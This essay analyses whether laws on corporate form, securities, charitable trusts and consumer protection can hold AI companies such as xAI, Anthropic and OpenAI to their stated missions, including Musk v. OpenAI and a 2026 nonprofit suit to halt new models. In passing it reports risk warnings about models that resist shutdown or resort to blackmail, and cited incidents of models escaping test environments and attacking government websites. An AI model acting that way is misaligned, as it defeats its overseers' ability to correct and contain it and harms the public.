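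xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024, two years before SpaceX bought it. If it had kept that status, any merger that ended the status would have needed a two-thirds vote of every class of stock, even if investors were happy with the price. Nothing suggests that Musk had the purchase in mind in 2024.

xAI now appears to operate through limited liability companies (LLCs), a more flexible form that has members instead of stockholders. Nevada filings list SpaceX as "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, according to Newser (2026), and the company challenged California's disclosure law under the name xAI LLC. How the original X.AI Corp. fits into this structure is unclear. Chapter 78B covers only corporations, so an LLC could not become a Nevada benefit corporation without first changing its form.

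Nevada law probably still governs the internal affairs of the holding company, but it has little practical effect when one parent controls the business. The duties that matter to outside investors are those SpaceX's directors owe under Texas law. SpaceX incorporated in Delaware in 2002 and reincorporated in Texas in February 2024. Its *Restated Certificate of Formation* and the earlier Texas *Certificate of Formation* both give its purpose as engaging in "any lawful act or activity" open to a Texas for-profit corporation. Neither commits the company to benefiting the public.

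Texas lets a for-profit company commit to a public benefit in its charter, so SpaceX could do so if Musk wanted it to, and he would face little opposition. Each Class B share carries ten votes, compared with one for each Class A share, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. SpaceX warned investors before its June 2026 listing that Musk would be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval.

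People who bought SpaceX shares partly for its AI business therefore have no public purpose to enforce. Like stockholders of any ordinary corporation, they can argue that careless AI development will cost the company money. In April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk agreed that xAI is a for-profit business and has not released its latest models as open source, Piedmont Exedra reported. xAI was also a for-profit business in 2023, when it was a benefit corporation.

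## Can other laws hold a company to its stated purpose?

Laws that don't depend on PBC status can hold a company liable for lying about its mission or harming people, but they rarely make it pursue the mission. More people can use these laws than can enforce a PBC's purpose, and they apply to more companies. Someone with one Anthropic share can sue over a false statement that cost them money, and a state attorney general can sue over deceptive advertising by SpaceX's AI business, which has no public purpose to enforce.

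### Misleading investors

Anthropic listed its stock in November 2026, so anyone who buys it on the market may have a claim under federal securities law if the company misled them. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, the document Anthropic used to sell its shares to the public. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission issued under a 1934 law, covers almost anything a company tells investors, including in press releases and interviews.

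| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Buyers whose shares came from the offering | Anyone who bought or sold the stock in reliance on the statement |
| What they must prove | The registration statement was false or misleading about something important, even if by an honest mistake | The company misled investors knowingly or recklessly, and they lost money as a result |
| What they can win | At most, the stock's fall below the offering price | The part of their loss that the false statement caused |
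| Time limit | One year after discovery, and three years after the offering | Two years after discovery, and five years after the violation |

Neither provision has an ownership threshold, and plaintiffs suing over their own losses do not have to ask the board first.

A Section 11 claim is easier to prove but can pay less. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the first-day close of about $97 could recover at most $13 a share if the price then fell to $70, because the calculation starts from the $83 offering price. They would also have to show that their shares came from the offering, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. That gets harder as insiders sell other shares on the same market, which Anthropic's chief financial officer did eight days after the listing.

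The main obstacle to suing a company over its stated mission is vagueness. Courts call boasts and broad aspirations "puffery" and reason that sensible investors do not rely on them, because they are not definite enough to be false. In 2017, the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard, which had promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive was allegedly breaking it. The judges considered the code aspirational because it described how people at the company should behave and did not promise that they always did.

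Anthropic's aim of benefiting humanity is at least as vague. So is Dario Amodei's remark on listing day, reported by the journalist Andrew Moran, that he wanted to improve the whole industry whether or not Anthropic was ahead of its rivals.

A stockholder could build a stronger case on a statement of fact, such as the founders' claim that they held back their most capable model until its safeguards were satisfactory. If internal emails showed that the company delayed the model for some other reason, a judge could find the statement false without deciding what benefits humanity. Opinions fall in between. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 Omnicare decision, a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" could support a claim if the company's own testers had reported the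 opposite.

Anthropic's warnings make all of these claims harder to win. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and of new models that arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard. Courts read a hopeful statement together with the warnings around it, so a specific warning about the thing that went wrong can defeat a claim. In 1995 Congress gave companies stronger protection for their forecasts but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on the older, judge-made rule for forecasts in its prospectus.

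Warning investors that something might happen does not protect a company that knows it already has. In 2018, Google found that a software bug had exposed data from users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, continued to refer investors to general warnings about such problems without mentioning the bug. An appeals court let the stockholders' case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress could raise the same problem if its staff already knew it had met that definition.

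Investors in a securities suit must also show a loss, and a company that neglects its purpose may not cause them one. Birch, the imaginary lab, made an extra $2 billion by releasing its model early. A suit becomes realistic if an accident later lowers the stock price and reveals that the company had misdescribed its safety work. Investors in listed PBCs can also sue over ordinary business problems. In 2023, stockholders of the shoe company Allbirds, a Delaware PBC, claimed that it had misled them about how an expansion into new products was hurting its core business. Their complaint concerned sales rather than the company's environmental mission.

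Even when investors win a suit over misleading statements about a company's purpose, the damages compensate them for overpaying for their shares. The company can go on neglecting its purpose as long as it stops misleading people about it.

### Contracts, charitable gifts and Musk v. OpenAI

A company can also sign a contract that gives a particular person or group the right to enforce its mission. Ben & Jerry's independent board got its authority from the agreement under which Unilever bought the company, so it had grounds to sue when Unilever overrode it. That right did not preserve the board's policy, because Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in the territories where the board had tried to stop sales (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

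Employees and customers drawn by a company's mission seldom have a contract that commits the company to it. A court would look for a definite promise that the company meant to be bound by, and a general statement of purpose is unlikely to qualify.

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI shows how hard it is even for a founder and major donor to enforce a mission without clear written terms. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the judge's account in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In August 2024, about three months after xAI's own benefit corporation status ended, he sued in federal court in California. He claimed that his gifts created a charitable trust, which arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and intends the recipient to be bound by it. He argued that OpenAI broke that trust by becoming a closed,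 profit-seeking business.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that took donations, so a court arguably had charitable property to protect. Anthropic and xAI were for-profit companies from the start, and their investors bought shares instead of making gifts.

In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor has no standing to enforce a charity's purpose. She explained that only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust until 1964, when the state's Supreme Court extended the right to others with a special interest. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue UCLA for failing to hire a qualified person for a professorship the donor had endowed. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue too, even though his money had passed through intermediaries.

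It was less clear whether Musk had attached any terms to his gifts. He claimed to have required OpenAI to remain open source and nonprofit, but Lovely pointed out in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that no contract or gift agreement recorded those restrictions. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because she considered it a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert. Gonzalez Rogers was more sympathetic to donors in her January 2026 ruling, accepting that a gift for a broad but identifiable purpose, such as medical research, can create a trust, while a gift for an organization's general purposes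 cannot. She left the question of which kind Musk had made to trial.

Musk's evidence included private notes from November 2017 by his co-founder Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI's for-profit arm to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit entity (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and one said it had generated value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

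On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors stopped after the questions about time limits and did not decide who was right, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust, so this claim failed if he knew or should have known about the breach before August 2021. The cut-off dates for his other claims were November 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI sent him draft terms for its for-profit arm in August 2018, and in September 2020 he complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when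 a new Microsoft investment led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits.

Musk said he would appeal, but other parts of his lawsuit were still pending, including antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. He therefore asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By mid-August the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed an appeal, according to a Chinese-language analysis, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The judge had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case.

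If Musk had won, his suit against OpenAI could have achieved far more than a suit over the balancing requirement. He had asked the court to make OpenAI's leaders and partners return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, to remove Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman, and to undo the restructuring.

Time limits make missions especially hard to enforce because companies often drift from them gradually. A donor or PBC stockholder who sues at the first small change has little to complain about, but one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late. The Court of Chancery generally uses three years as its guide for claims of breach of duty, so anyone who wants to challenge Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pledge to pause should probably sue by February 2029, even if the decision has not yet done visible harm.

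### False claims to the public

Consumer-protection laws prohibit deceptive claims in the sale of goods and services. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce them, and many states also let customers sue. An official generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, but usually does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Courts can order the company to stop and, in many cases, to pay penalties or refunds.

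These laws do not cover puffery either. In 2022, a federal judge in New York dismissed a customer's suit against Allbirds over its advertising about the environment and animal welfare. She did not think a reasonable customer would take cheerful claims about the lives of the company's sheep as statements of fact. The company had also explained how it calculated the carbon footprint of its shoes. A PBC is therefore fairly safe telling customers that it is good for the planet, but it risks liability if it gives them a false figure.

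Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, partly under the state's consumer law. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT and released it carelessly, and that this helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. The privacy group EPIC reports that the state wants the court to enforce Florida's deceptive-practices law, declare OpenAI's sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, and restrict the collection of children's data.

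In September, Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

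As the attorneys general and the press describe them, these claims concern the product and what OpenAI told people about it. A company with no public purpose in its charter could face the same suits. Anthropic could be more exposed to such suits than most of its competitors, because it advertises its concern for safety and so makes more statements that an official could check.

A false claim to be a benefit corporation would be easier to prove than a false claim to benefit humanity, because state records show whether a company is a benefit corporation. Musk's lawyer wrongly called xAI one in May 2025, but a lawyer's remark is not much like an advertisement. An attorney general would have a better case if xAI itself had used the label to sell chatbot subscriptions, but would have to show that customers cared about the company's legal form. Investors who bought xAI's private shares because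 of such a claim could try suing under Rule 10b-5, which also covers private sales, but they would have to explain why they relied on the claim when the company's charter was a public record.

State attorneys general supervise charities, which gives them another power over OpenAI that they do not have over Anthropic or xAI. In *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, the consumer group Public Citizen urged California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025 under an agreement with the attorneys general. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, and can appoint every director. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the attorneys general still require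 the Foundation to focus on safety and security, but that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement. Anthropic has no comparable agreement with state officials, so it can change its purpose without asking them.

### The suit to stop new models

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reported.

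The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. The groups claim that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the community. They cite incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and attacked government websites, and they argue that much worse harm is possible.

A private plaintiff can sue under the unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property, which is probably why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time an organization spends responding to a threat to its mission can count as such a loss. Private plaintiffs can obtain court orders and the return of money a company took from them, but not damages.

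Press accounts of the complaint do not mention any company's charter purpose, and the main claim does not need one. Google, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations, yet the nonprofits accuse them of the same conduct as Anthropic and OpenAI. The suit therefore covers the business that xAI started, even though xAI's public benefit purpose ended in 2024. Anthropic's purpose could still come up as evidence. The nonprofits might argue that the company has not met its own standard of responsible development, and Anthropic might point to its safety work to show that it takes the standard seriously.

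The companies' candor about risk could also hurt them here. The complaint cites remarks by Amodei and Musk that AI could destroy civilization. Such warnings protect a company under securities law because investors knew the risks when they bought, but in a nuisance case they help show that the company knew its product was dangerous and kept building it.

The nonprofits will still have difficulty winning a complete halt. The companies will probably argue that the worst harms are speculative and that legislators, not one state judge, should decide whether to halt an industry. A judge could also order something narrower, such as better containment during tests. If the groups did win a complete halt, the order would limit Anthropic far more than any stockholder suit over its purpose is likely to. It would also stop the company from developing advanced AI, which is part of what its charter promises.
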